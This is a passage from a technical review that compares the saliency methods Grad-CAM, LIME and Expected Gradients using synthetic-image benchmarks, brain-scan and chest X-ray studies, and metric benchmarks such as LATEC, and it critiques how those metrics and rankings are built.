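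Less of the attribution usually fell on the shapes when the noise was smooth. LIME's maps often made no sense for any of the three types of network. When the shapes could move and rotate over smooth noise, nearly all methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network.

Some of the attribution on smooth background probably reflects what the network used, although Clark and colleagues count it as an error because those pixels aren't statistically related to the label. In the simplest task, a linear classifier was right on 89.7% of pictures with white noise and 100% with smooth noise, even though the shapes had a lower weight in the smooth mixture (0.02 instead of 0.03). We would expect this if the classifier used neighbouring pixels to cancel the noise.

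The edge detector's win is also weaker evidence against the explanation methods than it seems, because shapes on a smooth background are easy to outline, and Clark and colleagues warn that the movable shapes stood out unusually clearly. Still, the result shows that a map can score well on these pictures without containing any information about the network.

### When the network needs only part of the region

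A network may also use only part of the region that determines the label. In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan (2020) drew synthetic cells, some of which differed only in the colour of their rectangular border. Under the benchmark, a map should mark the whole border, but a network could identify the colour from one short piece. They tested GradientSHAP and Guided Grad-CAM, a finer variant of Grad-CAM, but neither plain Grad-CAM nor LIME. Most methods scored poorly, but the scoring was strict, since a pixel counted as correct only if the map gave it the right level of importance.

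A similar problem affects *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020). Its networks answer questions about pictures of simple objects, so the question determines which object matters, such as the cube in "What colour is the small cube?" But a network can't find the small cube without ruling out the other objects, so some attribution to them could be correct. The benchmark compared ten methods, and some of its results contradicted earlier comparisons.

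In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) dealt with the problem by measuring what the network used. They generated 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. There are 2,592 possible combinations, so most species can be recognised from fewer than five parts. On average, fewer than one of the other 49 species has the same tail and wings as a given species. A network could therefore ignore the feet and still classify the bird correctly.

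They redrew each test bird with one part missing and recorded how far the class score fell. The training pictures also included birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak wasn't a new kind of input for the network. That makes the comparison much cleaner than hiding patches of a photograph. They then compared the ranking of the parts by attribution with their ranking by effect on the score.

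The study included Grad-CAM, LIME and Integrated Gradients, but not Expected Gradients. Among the methods that work on all three networks tested, Integrated Gradients did best on average. LIME was about as good as Integrated Gradients at finding the parts that mattered but poor at ranking them, as we would expect because its segments cut across parts. Grad-CAM tended to miss parts, possibly because they are small compared with its grid cells. Every method was weak at ranking, so a map may correctly mark both the beak and the tail but misrepresent which matters more.

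Removing one part at a time can make important parts look unimportant. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the classification, removing only one changes nothing. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats the parts as if the network processed each one separately.

### Known regions in unaltered brain scans

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, changed the prediction target rather than the images. They used about 45,000 brain scans and trained three-dimensional ResNet-50 networks to predict one measurement of one brain region, such as the volume of the caudate. A network could normally estimate this from the size of the whole brain or from other regions, so they removed the variation that the measurement shared with the rest of the brain and had the network predict only what remained.

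They checked the result by blanking out the region and training a new network. The share of variation in the pallidum's brightness that the network could predict fell from 74% to zero. For the other regions in the table below, it fell to 4% or less.

They then ranked about 100 brain regions by attribution and counted a hit if the correct one was among the top three. Random rankings would hit about 3% of the time. The table shows Grad-CAM's hit rates at the end of each of the network's four groups of layers, with SmoothGrad's in the last column for comparison.

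| Region and measurement | Group 1 (finest grid) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (last) | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 1% | 20% | 90% | 71% | 99% |
| Putamen, brightness | 2% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Caudate, volume | 5% | 27% | 8% | 84% | 100% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 4% | 6% | 65% | 6% | 99% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 2% | 2% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
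| Orbital gyrus, area | 3% | 9% | 4% | 68% | 99% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 1% | 13% | 18% | 61% | 99% |

Siegel and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is unreliable at every layer. The table supports that, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM always fails. For three of the eight regions, the hit rate was at most 28% at every layer. For the other five, it was above 60% at one or more layers. But the best layer varied by region, and a user who doesn't already know the decisive region can't tell which layer to use.

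These misses are stronger evidence against Grad-CAM than the stray attribution in the bird study. The networks needed the target region, and SmoothGrad found it in almost every scan, so the location was recoverable from the same networks. Siegel and colleagues think Grad-CAM suits large objects made of simpler parts, while the evidence in a brain scan is often small or diffuse. Grad-CAM's zeroing step may also contribute, because it discards cells that lower the output, and when a network predicts an unusually small volume, the evidence lowers the output. The study didn't test LIME or Expected Gradients.

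Attribution outside the target region is harder to judge. To predict what is unusual about one region, the network has to compare it with the rest of the brain, which therefore acts as a suppressor. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that medical users want to see the region directly related to the prediction. That preference is reasonable, but it means the score measures usefulness as well as faithfulness.

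### Planting evidence and blocking access

Planting evidence makes part of a picture necessary, while the masked VGG network described earlier makes part of it irrelevant. The two designs therefore expose opposite errors:

| Experiment | What it establishes | Error it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels and a planted mark | Accurate answers depend on the marked region | Missing the region | Whether other pixels also change the score |
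| Blanking out a region and training a new network | The rest of the picture can't predict the answer alone | Missing the region | Whether the rest helps in combination |
| Removing a part and querying the same network | How much that part changes this score | Ranking the parts wrongly | Parts that can replace each other |
| Setting the network's weights for a region to zero | Pixels that no connected cell can see can't change any score | Highlighting those pixels | Which of the other pixels matter |

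Blocking gives the cleaner proof because a disconnected pixel can't act as a shortcut, a suppressor or a distraction, whatever the network learned. But it requires a specially built network, and a completely blank map would pass the test. Planting works with any network and, unlike blocking, can expose a map that misses the evidence. An experimenter could combine the two by planting a mark in one part of the picture and cutting the network off from another.

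### Artefact or real reliance on background?

People who explain an ordinary classifier can test a map by changing the picture. If the map highlights the snow behind a husky, they can replace the snow with several other realistic backgrounds and see how the class score changes. Realistic backgrounds avoid the unfamiliar pictures that LIME creates when it fills in parts of an image.

If the score changes, the network uses the background. The next step is to train a separate classifier on backgrounds alone. If that classifier predicts the label, the snow is probably a shortcut that fails when the scenery changes. If it doesn't, the background may be helping the network by cancelling noise, as in the lighting example, or it may be interfering with the classification. Checking whether the network makes more mistakes with the new backgrounds helps distinguish the two.

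If the score stays the same, the highlight may be an artefact, but the snow could also be backup evidence that matters only when the dog is hard to see. Hiding the dog and then replacing the background again can separate these cases. If the replacement still doesn't change the score, an artefact is the best explanation. This conclusion applies only to the replacements tried, since a network that gives the same score for snow and sand might give a different one for water.

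These checks require someone to suspect a particular shortcut first. Yilun Zhou and colleagues point out that anyone who already knows about a watermark can compare pictures with and without it and doesn't need a saliency map. The maps are supposed to reveal shortcuts nobody thought of, but of the five alterations, they were worst at detecting blurring, the one least like an object.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary photographs?

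One clear failure on an artificial image proves that a method can fail, but the evidence on how often it fails on other images is mixed.

Hesse and colleagues also tried textured body parts and real photographs as backgrounds. The networks learned to ignore these additions, and the results hardly changed. Integrated Gradients' lead also agreed with earlier work on gradient-based methods. However, all the methods that work on any network scored better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, and the order of some methods changed from one network to another, even on the same birds. A ranking from cartoon birds is therefore a weak guide to how the methods would rank for a different network on photographs.

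Viviano and colleagues found that, on the pictures of crosses, networks whose maps matched the crosses better also did better on the test pictures. On real medical images, they found no strong link between the two. Results from the crosses alone would have suggested that a sensible-looking map is a good sign that a network will work elsewhere.

Siegel and colleagues found that the ranking of methods reversed between brain scans and photographs. On 7,769 ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM placed a relatively high share of its attribution on the object, and SmoothGrad did worse. The researchers take this as evidence that Grad-CAM suits photographs better than scans, but they judged the two kinds of image by different standards. They had verified that the network needed the target region in the scans, whereas for the photographs they used outlines of the object, which favour any method that highlights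 objects, whether or not the network relied on the whole object.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the XAI-TRIS pictures and a more realistic set of brain scans with artificial lesions, which have irregular shapes and real anatomy around them. It also tunes each method's settings on separate pictures before the final test. This is fairer to LIME, which the bird study ran with its default settings.

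The bird study uses real photographs, but its networks had only one cue worth learning. An ordinary classifier combines many cues, so its maps should be harder to get right. The test was also lenient about location, because a watermark's letters fill only a small part of the rectangle in which they can appear, and a map that highlighted the entire rectangle would have scored 100%. GradientSHAP's 82% therefore shows only that the method can find the approximate area of a real stamp on an X-ray, not the stamp itself.

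## Why scores and agreement measures rank the three methods differently

For most photographs, nobody knows which region decided the classification, so researchers use indirect scores, such as how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly. Two large benchmarks used such scores to rank all three methods, and their rankings conflict.

Klein and colleagues' benchmark, LATEC, scores 17 methods with 20 metrics. Its image part covers photographs, retinal scans and aerial scenes, and uses two convolutional networks and one transformer. For each metric, they ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 17, then averaged the ranks. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the August 2026 benchmark, applied 13 methods to eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs and reported the scores themselves.

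| Lower is better in every row | Expected Gradients / GradientSHAP | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATEC, faithfulness (average rank) | 5.9 | 8.0 | 14.7 |
| LATEC, robustness (average rank) | 4.2 | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| LATEC, simplicity (average rank) | 17.0 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| August benchmark, sensitivity to small changes, ResNet-50 | 0.963 | 0.273 | 1.312 |

Expected Gradients is more robust than Grad-CAM in LATEC, but in the August benchmark Grad-CAM's maps are about three and a half times as steady as those of Expected Gradients on a ResNet-50. LIME ranks last in every comparison except simplicity, where LATEC ranks it first, Grad-CAM second and Expected Gradients last.

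### What the scores measure

LATEC has 11 faithfulness metrics. Most of them remove or add parts of the picture and check whether the network's output changes as the map implies. Insertion and deletion work this way, and so does faithfulness correlation, which blacks out random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the attributions of those pixels. Sufficiency leaves the picture unchanged and checks whether pictures with similar maps get the same label.

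The six robustness metrics measure how much the map changes when the picture changes. The one that both benchmarks use is max-sensitivity:

$$\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\;\lVert \phi(y)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the map for picture $x$, and $y$ is any picture within a small distance $r$ of $x$. Software can't try every $y$, so it tries a few at random, 10 in LATEC and three in the August benchmark. Another metric, continuity, slides the picture sideways. Three "relative stability" metrics divide the change in the map by the change in the picture, the network's internal values and the network's output, respectively.

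A method that always returned the same grey square would be perfectly robust, with a max-sensitivity of zero, but its maps would be useless. RISE came close to this in the August benchmark. It had the best average robustness, but its maps were almost flat, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a concentration scale where 0 is a flat map and 1 is a single bright pixel.

LATEC measures simplicity by how unevenly the attribution is spread, its entropy, and how many pixels exceed a threshold. All three metrics treat each pixel separately, so we could shuffle the pixels of a Grad-CAM map into noise without changing its score. Klein and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM's maps look less noisy than those of many methods that ranked above it for simplicity, and they advise caution with these scores. Expected Gradients ranks last because it spreads attribution over many pixels, but we can infer little from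 this about whether people find its maps hard to read.

### An average rank depends on which metrics get a vote

Klein and colleagues compared metrics in pairs and found that the three relative stability metrics usually rank methods alike. Expected Gradients came first on all three, and Grad-CAM came sixth. These metrics make up half of the robustness average, so they largely determine it. If we count them as a single metric, the averages become 5.8 for Expected Gradients and 6.8 for Grad-CAM, and the gap shrinks from 2.3 ranks to 1. LIME stays far behind at 13.3.

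Faithfulness rankings depend heavily on the size of the pieces that a metric adds or removes. LATEC's insertion metric adds 50 pixels at a time, which suits methods that rank individual pixels. Expected Gradients came first on it and LIME came last. On another metric, which removes whole colour segments, Expected Gradients fell to ninth and LIME rose to twelfth. Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++, two close relatives of Grad-CAM, came ninth and thirteenth on insertion but took the top two places when segments were removed.

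Klein and colleagues describe the clearest case of this bias, in which a method tends to score better on a metric that works the same way. Occlusion slides a square patch over the picture and records how the output changes. It ranked third on a metric that also covers square regions, but sixteenth on one that flips pixels in small batches. LATEC uses many metrics and reports how much they disagree, which is sensible, although 20 metrics that work in similar ways don't provide 20 independent checks.

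Ranks also exaggerate small differences, because methods get separate places even when their scores are practically the same. In the August benchmark, faithfulness correlation on a ResNet-50 was 0.016 for Grad-CAM, 0.013 for LIME and −0.014 for GradientSHAP, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores for individual pictures had a standard deviation of more than 0.2, and a test across the eight networks found no evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57). LATEC uses the same metric, with more repetitions per picture, and ranks LIME fourteenth of seventeen methods on it.

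The August benchmark's other faithfulness score removes pixels step by step and correlates each drop in output with the attribution removed. It favours Grad-CAM on the ResNet-50, with 0.229 against 0.034 for GradientSHAP and 0.015 for LIME. But averaging over all eight networks gives 0.069 for GradientSHAP, 0.057 for Grad-CAM and −0.066 for LIME, which is the same order as in LATEC. The top two are very close, and the differences among all the methods just missed statistical significance after correction. So the two benchmarks conflict less over faithfulness than they appear to on the ResNet-50 alone.

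### Grad-CAM's steadiness depends on the network

The same thing happens with robustness. These are the max-sensitivity scores for all eight networks in the August benchmark, where lower is steadier:

| Network | Grad-CAM | GradientSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.273 | 0.963 | 1.312 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.939 | 1.420 | 1.677 |
| Swin-B | 0.204 | 1.610 | 1.896 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.182 | 1.250 | 1.787 |
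| MaxViT-S | 0.289 | 1.400 | 3.179 |
| MobileViT | 0.211 | 0.950 | 1.501 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 1.194 | 1.050 | 1.266 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 1.700 | 1.120 | 1.629 |

Grad-CAM is by far the steadiest of the three methods on five networks and the least steady on two. One of those two is ViT-B/16, a plain transformer in which every image patch can exchange information with every other. LATEC's transformer is also this type and accounts for a third of LATEC's image results.

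LATEC's rankings also depend on the type of network. On convolutional networks, Grad-CAM and Expected Gradients tied for first place in robustness. On the transformer, Expected Gradients tied for first again, but Grad-CAM dropped to around twelfth. Grad-CAM's faithfulness rank also fell, from third to between ninth and tenth, while Expected Gradients stayed first. A method that does well on one type of network and badly on the other gets a middling rank when the results are averaged.

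This probably accounts for part of the reversal between the benchmarks. On max-sensitivity alone, LATEC ranks Expected Gradients seventh, Grad-CAM twelfth and LIME sixteenth. GradientSHAP is also steadier than Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 in the August benchmark. Klein and colleagues don't break this metric down by network, so we can't tell whether Grad-CAM would have come out ahead on their ResNet-50 alone.

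The steadiness figures also depend on the software. Grad-CAM's average max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 in the August benchmark to 0.27 when the same team remeasured it with its own short implementation and 100 pictures. The team attributed the difference to the code library and the choice of layer. The new figure would make Grad-CAM the steadiest of the three on that network as well.

Even with the original figures, eight networks are too few for fine distinctions between methods. Among the 11 methods that ran on every network, the average robustness rank is 4.4 for Grad-CAM, 8.3 for GradientSHAP and 9.9 for LIME. Under the benchmark's test, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least 5.34 apart. Grad-CAM's lead over LIME is barely large enough to be significant, but its lead over GradientSHAP is too small.

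### Absolute values and rescaling

Before scoring a map, LATEC keeps only the positive attributions, while the August benchmark takes absolute values, so evidence against the class counts as much as evidence for it. This choice hardly affects Grad-CAM, which has already removed its negative cells, but it can change a GradientSHAP map a great deal.

Suppose a patch covering a dog's head contains pixel attributions of +5 and −1, and a patch of grass contains +3 and −3. The grass has no net effect on the score.

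| How we combine the pixels | Head | Grass | Share on the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take absolute values, then add up (August benchmark) | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Drop negatives, then add up (LATEC) | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| Add up, then drop negatives | 4 | 0 | 100% |

The last row is the closest to what Grad-CAM and LIME do by design. Grad-CAM adds up its feature maps before it removes negative totals, and LIME measures the net effect of hiding a whole segment. Expected Gradients, the pixel-level method, is the only one of the three that loses the cancellation between positive and negative values when the benchmark discards the signs. GradientSHAP maps contain a lot of speckle with alternating signs, so this loss may be large.

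After that, both benchmarks rescale the maps. The August benchmark stretches each one to run from 0 to 1, so the brightest pixel sets the scale for the whole map. For example, a map with the values 10, 4, 4 and 0 becomes 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. If a slight change to the picture lowers the 10 to an 8, the rescaled map is 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Rescaling has hidden the drop in the brightest pixel and made the two unchanged values appear to rise. In a speckled map, the maximum can be one extreme pixel, which may be unstable. Grad-CAM's maximum is probably steadier because it belongs to a cell that sums hundreds of feature maps.

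### Too few samples

LIME's poor results in LATEC need qualifying because Klein and colleagues gave it only 10 altered copies of each picture, where the usual default is 1,000. To save time, they also replaced the colour segments with a plain grid of 16 × 16 pixel squares, which divides a picture 224 pixels wide into 196 squares. Ten copies are too few to determine 196 coefficients, one for each square. The lasso regression they used sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and with 10 copies it can normally give no more than 10 squares any attribution.

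LATEC tested whether reasonable changes to the settings would alter the rankings, but only for the five top-ranked methods, and LIME ranked far below those on images. LATEC therefore shows that a severely cut-down LIME does badly on images, but its advice against using LIME for complex inputs is broader than this evidence supports.

The number of copies may not be the only factor. On point clouds, which describe a three-dimensional object by a set of points, LIME also used 10 copies but had the best average faithfulness rank of any method. The fitting procedure, networks and objects were different too, so it's hard to say what explains the result.

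GradientSHAP may have the same problem in the August benchmark, though this is an inference. LATEC used 40 samples per map. The August benchmark doesn't report how many samples it used, but it used Captum, whose default is five. GradientSHAP took 33 milliseconds per map on average, about as long as a single plain gradient and far less than the 480 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients. This is consistent with a small number of samples, but the evidence is weak because SmoothGrad also averages several gradients and took only 21 milliseconds.

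Sampling noise matters here because max-sensitivity compares two maps. If each map uses new random draws, they will differ even when the picture doesn't. For two signed maps of equal size with a correlation of $r$, averaging zero, the difference relative to the size of either map is

$$\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If two runs on the same picture produce maps that correlate at 0.5, the difference between the maps is as large as either map. At 0.95, it is about a third as large. The August benchmark fixed the random seed for several methods that use random numbers, but its list of these methods doesn't include GradientSHAP or LIME. If the random draws for those two did vary, part of their apparent sensitivity to the picture is disagreement between runs. We can't use this formula to subtract that noise from the published scores because the benchmark's maps are unsigned and rescaled.

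The two benchmarks may also have used different reference images. On the ResNet-50, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients had the same concentration score in the August benchmark, 0.616, and nearly the same faithfulness and localisation scores. In LATEC's simplicity ranking, Integrated Gradients came third and Expected Gradients came last. The August benchmark's GradientSHAP may have compared each picture with a single blank reference, which would make it a noisy version of Integrated Gradients and a different method from the one LATEC tested under the same name.

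### Coarse maps and bounding boxes

Localisation scores compare a map with the position of the object. In the simplest, the pointing game, a map earns a point if its brightest pixel falls inside a rectangle drawn around the object. In the August benchmark, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on the transformer Swin-B, against 0.86 for LIME and 0.73 for GradientSHAP.

A high score is easy to get on this test because the rectangles cover 59% of the picture on average, and even a randomly chosen pixel scored 0.61. The objects are also mostly near the middle, so any compact map that peaks around the centre will do well. The test doesn't penalise Grad-CAM for the size of its cells, which are 32 pixels across on a 7 × 7 grid. On the ResNet-50, all three methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98.

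The researchers therefore added a stricter score, the share of the map's total attribution that lies inside the object's exact outline. A random map would get 0.18. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from 1.00 to 0.51, so about half of its attribution lay outside the object. On the ResNet-50 it fell from 0.98 to 0.58. No method scored above 0.60 on any network.

However, the stricter score both replaces the rectangle with an outline and counts the whole map instead of one pixel. Based on the average areas, the object fills about 31% of its rectangle (0.18/0.59). A map that covered the rectangle evenly and left the rest blank would therefore have a perfect pointing-game score and a stricter score of about 0.31. Grad-CAM's 0.51 on Swin-B is clearly better than that, but its perfect pointing-game score doesn't show how much better.

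The stricter score also changes how Grad-CAM compares with other methods. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the picture, tied with Grad-CAM or beat it on five of the eight networks. The benchmark doesn't include the stricter score for LIME or GradientSHAP, so we don't know whether they would beat Grad-CAM too.

Resolution also distorts the comparison of how concentrated the maps are. On the ResNet-50, LIME scored 0.760, GradientSHAP 0.616 and Grad-CAM 0.597. According to the paper, these scores should not be read as a ranking of quality, because a map made of a few large pieces can score as concentrated simply for having so few.

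### Where Grad-CAM loses the object

Grad-CAM loses its advantage on EfficientViT, a family of transformers that uses linear attention to exchange information between parts of the picture with less computation. On the larger version, EfficientViT-B2, the pointing-game scores were 0.55 for Grad-CAM, 0.84 for GradientSHAP and 0.90 for LIME. A random pixel would have scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM. On the stricter score, Grad-CAM got 0.27, not far above the 0.18 for a random map. In the example pictures, Grad-CAM's highlights lie in the corners and background.

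*Does Explainability Transfer?* attributes the failure to EfficientViT's linear attention, which lets every cell use information from the whole picture. The grid's resolution can't be the cause, because EfficientViT ends in a 7 × 7 grid like Swin-B's. In a check on 20 pictures, the strength of EfficientViT's last-layer response varied only about half as much from cell to cell as Swin-B's. With so little variation, small differences between cells can decide where Grad-CAM's peak falls.

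Its maps still look focused, with a concentration score of 0.752 on EfficientViT-B2, higher than on any network outside this family. Someone who judged maps by their focus would therefore have preferred the ones that missed the object.

A misplaced highlight might even accurately describe the grid. If a corner cell has collected information about the dog from across the picture, the network may use that cell. The error would then come from the last step, which paints the cell's value onto the pixels in the corner. We saw a milder form of this in ResNets, whose receptive fields are also very large. The benchmark didn't test which explanation is right.

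Rankings in general carried over poorly between networks. The average correlation between two networks' localisation rankings was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over well, except for those of Grad-CAM and its relatives, but none of their three image networks used linear attention.

### How far the maps agree with each other

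Researchers can compare the maps directly instead of scoring each one. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, using a classifier that combines six networks to identify the parasite species in blood smears. They kept the brightest 25% of each map and measured the Jaccard overlap for each pair (the area the two maps share divided by the total area they cover).

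| Pair | Overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The SHAP variant here is DeepSHAP. Like Expected Gradients, it compares a picture with reference images, but it has its own rules for passing credit back through the network, so the results are only a rough guide to Expected Gradients.

Two maps that each highlight a quarter of the picture have an overlap of 0.63 when they share 77% of their highlighted pixels, and 0.54 when they share 70%. Two unrelated maps of that size would overlap by about 0.14. An overlap is hard to interpret without its cut-off, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how much of the picture the maps highlight. It would be 0.33 if both maps highlighted half the picture, and 0.05 if they highlighted a tenth.

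The agreement could also come from the images, which are tight crops around a parasite. Even a map that just favoured the centre overlapped with the marked parasite region by 0.41. Three methods that all tend to highlight the centre will overlap whatever the network does.

Bitew and colleagues made only 100 altered copies for LIME and never repeated a run. They acknowledge that unstable maps may cause some of the disagreement.

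Their main result is that the classifier was right more often when more methods "supported" its answer. Accuracy was 73.8% when no map did and 89.5% when all three did. A map counted as support if it overlapped with the region that people had marked, not if it matched the other maps, so nobody could compute support for a new blood smear without markings. Combining support with the classifier's own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than confidence alone (0.836 versus 0.812, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

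The pilot was small, with 250 images from one public collection, only 60 of which were held out for testing. Its figure of 0.25 for the overlap between a random map and the marked region is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. If the random maps highlighted a quarter of the crop, as the real ones did, an overlap of 0.25 would mean that the marked region filled the entire crop. Then no map could overlap with it by more than 0.25, yet Grad-CAM's average was 0.76. The random maps may have had a different cut-off.

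In *Beyond Accuracy*, another malaria study, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) chose more carefully which maps to compare. They compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which is equally coarse, and Integrated Gradients with a gradient-based SHAP that is in effect Expected Gradients. The two coarse methods disagreed across large connected areas, which were around the parasite's edge in some networks and inside it in others. The two fine-grained methods disagreed in scattered dots.

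Matching the resolution doesn't remove disagreement, but it makes it easier to interpret. We can investigate a large area that only one coarse map highlights, while a scatter of dots may only reflect sampling noise or a different reference image. Kanamugire and Djoumessi also made the insertion and deletion tests comparable across all four methods by ranking the same 196 square patches for each. Every method beat a random order on every network they tested.

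### Should the maps agree at all?

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the network only if both methods use the same definition of a missing feature, the same reference, the same path from reference to input and the same way of altering the picture. Otherwise it mostly reflects the choice of method. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, which compared six attribution methods across four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between pairs of methods. In their view, many of those pairs measured different things.

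The proposed protocol starts by checking that both methods explain the same output and assign attributions to the same units. The next step is to compare their references and their definitions of a missing feature. Researchers then rerun each method with a much larger computational budget to see how far the original map was from its limit. They should report a real disagreement only if the methods still disagree after these steps.

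This is good advice, but the principle behind it is too strong for these three methods. Grad-CAM has no reference image and no path, so it can never meet the conditions. If we took the principle literally, we could never learn anything about the network from a conflict between Grad-CAM and LIME.

Two methods can disagree about how much a region matters because they measure different things, but the masked VGG shows that this doesn't explain every disagreement. Pixels in its dead zone can't affect the score, so their correct attribution is zero under any reference, path or way of hiding pixels. When Grad-CAM highlights an animal in that strip and another method leaves it blank, Grad-CAM is wrong.

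### A fairer comparison

For the three methods, we can get most of the way to a common question with a few changes.

All three should explain the same class score, for the same class. This mainly affects LIME, which users often run on the probability instead.

The three explanations also need the same spatial units. The simplest choice on a ResNet-50 is Grad-CAM's 7 × 7 grid, before any enlargement. LIME can use those 49 squares as its segments, and we can add up the Expected Gradients attributions of the pixels in each square, so every method produces 49 numbers. Comparing enlarged maps pixel by pixel adds no information about Grad-CAM, because all 50,176 of its pixel values are computed from the same 49. LIME also varies less between runs with so few segments. By the earlier estimate for 1,000 copies and a fit of 0.4, two runs would correlate at about 0.93.

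We have to apply the sign rule after adding up the values, as in the last row of the table with the dog's head and the grass. We can either keep negative totals for all three methods, which means leaving out Grad-CAM's zeroing step, or remove them from all three. Keeping them is better because they show which squares count against the class.

LIME's coefficients approximate summed path attributions when the reference is the filled-in picture, so LIME and Expected Gradients should share one definition of "missing". We can replace each hidden square with the matching square from a randomly drawn reference image, rather than filling it with its mean colour, and give Expected Gradients the same set of references. The pasted squares will still have visible edges. Grad-CAM uses no reference, and its values add up to a different total from those of Expected Gradients, so we should compare the pattern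 of the values and not their size.

Finally, each method that uses random numbers needs at least two runs with different draws. Without them we can't tell disagreement from noise. If repeated runs of one method correlate at $r_1$ and those of another at $r_2$, and the noise in the two methods is independent, then even two methods with identical underlying maps would on average show a correlation of only about

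$$\sqrt{r_1\,r_2}$$

With reliabilities of 0.5 for LIME and 0.8 for Expected Gradients, that ceiling is 0.63, so an observed correlation of 0.6 would not indicate disagreement. If both reliabilities were 0.95, the ceiling would be 0.95. A correlation of 0.6 would then be well below it, and the conflict would need another explanation.

Comparing the methods on a grid of 49 squares removes the fine detail from Expected Gradients. Because Grad-CAM has wide receptive fields, its evidence can also appear one square away from where the other methods put it, so it's worth checking whether a conflict disappears when we average each square with its neighbours. If the conflict remains, we can apply the replacement test described earlier for backgrounds to the disputed squares.

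## What users can learn from the maps: chest X-rays and user studies

Hospitals can show doctors a saliency map beside each of a classifier's diagnoses, hoping the doctors will notice when the classifier has relied on the wrong part of the image. This can work only if the maps of wrong diagnoses look different from the maps of correct ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with all three methods.

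### Can a map reveal a wrong diagnosis at a new hospital?

Two networks, DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16, were trained on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. Both were then tested on X-rays of new patients from the same hospital and on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks checked for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, and flagged those they classified as present. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the source of the X-rays.

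The researchers ran LIME with quickshift segments and 1,000 altered copies per X-ray, and replaced hidden segments with zeros. They ran Expected Gradients, which they call SHAP, with 50 reference X-rays and 100 samples per map. Because both methods are slow, the researchers ran them on at most 500 X-rays from each source, but they computed Grad-CAM maps for every flag. They used only the positive attributions.

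These settings are reasonable, but some of the artefacts remain. With LIME's default segmentation, an X-ray 320 pixels wide would have about 160 segments, so two runs could still differ noticeably. All 50 reference X-rays came from the NIH, so an Expected Gradients map for a patient in Hanoi explains why the X-ray scores higher than typical American ones, and differences in exposure or framing could affect the map.

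The researchers summarised each map by its enrichment:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the picture that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers half of the picture and contains 80% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.6. A map that spreads its attribution evenly has an $E$ of 1. If wrong flags tend to come from evidence outside the chest, such as a label in the corner, their maps should have lower values of $E$.

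The next table shows how well enrichment separated DenseNet-121's correct flags from its wrong ones. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row uses the network's confidence instead, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for raising a flag.

| Value used to rank the flags | NIH (training hospital) | Hanoi |
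|---|---|---|
| Enrichment, Grad-CAM | 0.484 | 0.618 |
| Enrichment, LIME | 0.496 | 0.600 |
| Enrichment, Expected Gradients | 0.454 | 0.556 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.685 |

At the training hospital, none of the three methods helped identify errors. In Hanoi, all three gave some information about errors, but less than the model's confidence did. At Stanford, Grad-CAM was no better than guessing, and LIME scored 0.411, which means its maps tended to be more concentrated for wrong flags than for correct ones. For ViT-B/16, all three methods scored between 0.47 and 0.55 at every site, while confidence scored at least 0.65.

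Users can learn little about individual patients even from the Hanoi result, because much of it comes from combining different findings. The median enrichment there was 1.94 for enlarged hearts and 1.33 for infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung. If flags for enlarged hearts are also right more often, enrichment will separate correct flags from wrong ones overall, even if it can't do so among infiltration flags. Within individual findings, Grad-CAM's median score in Hanoi was 0.53.

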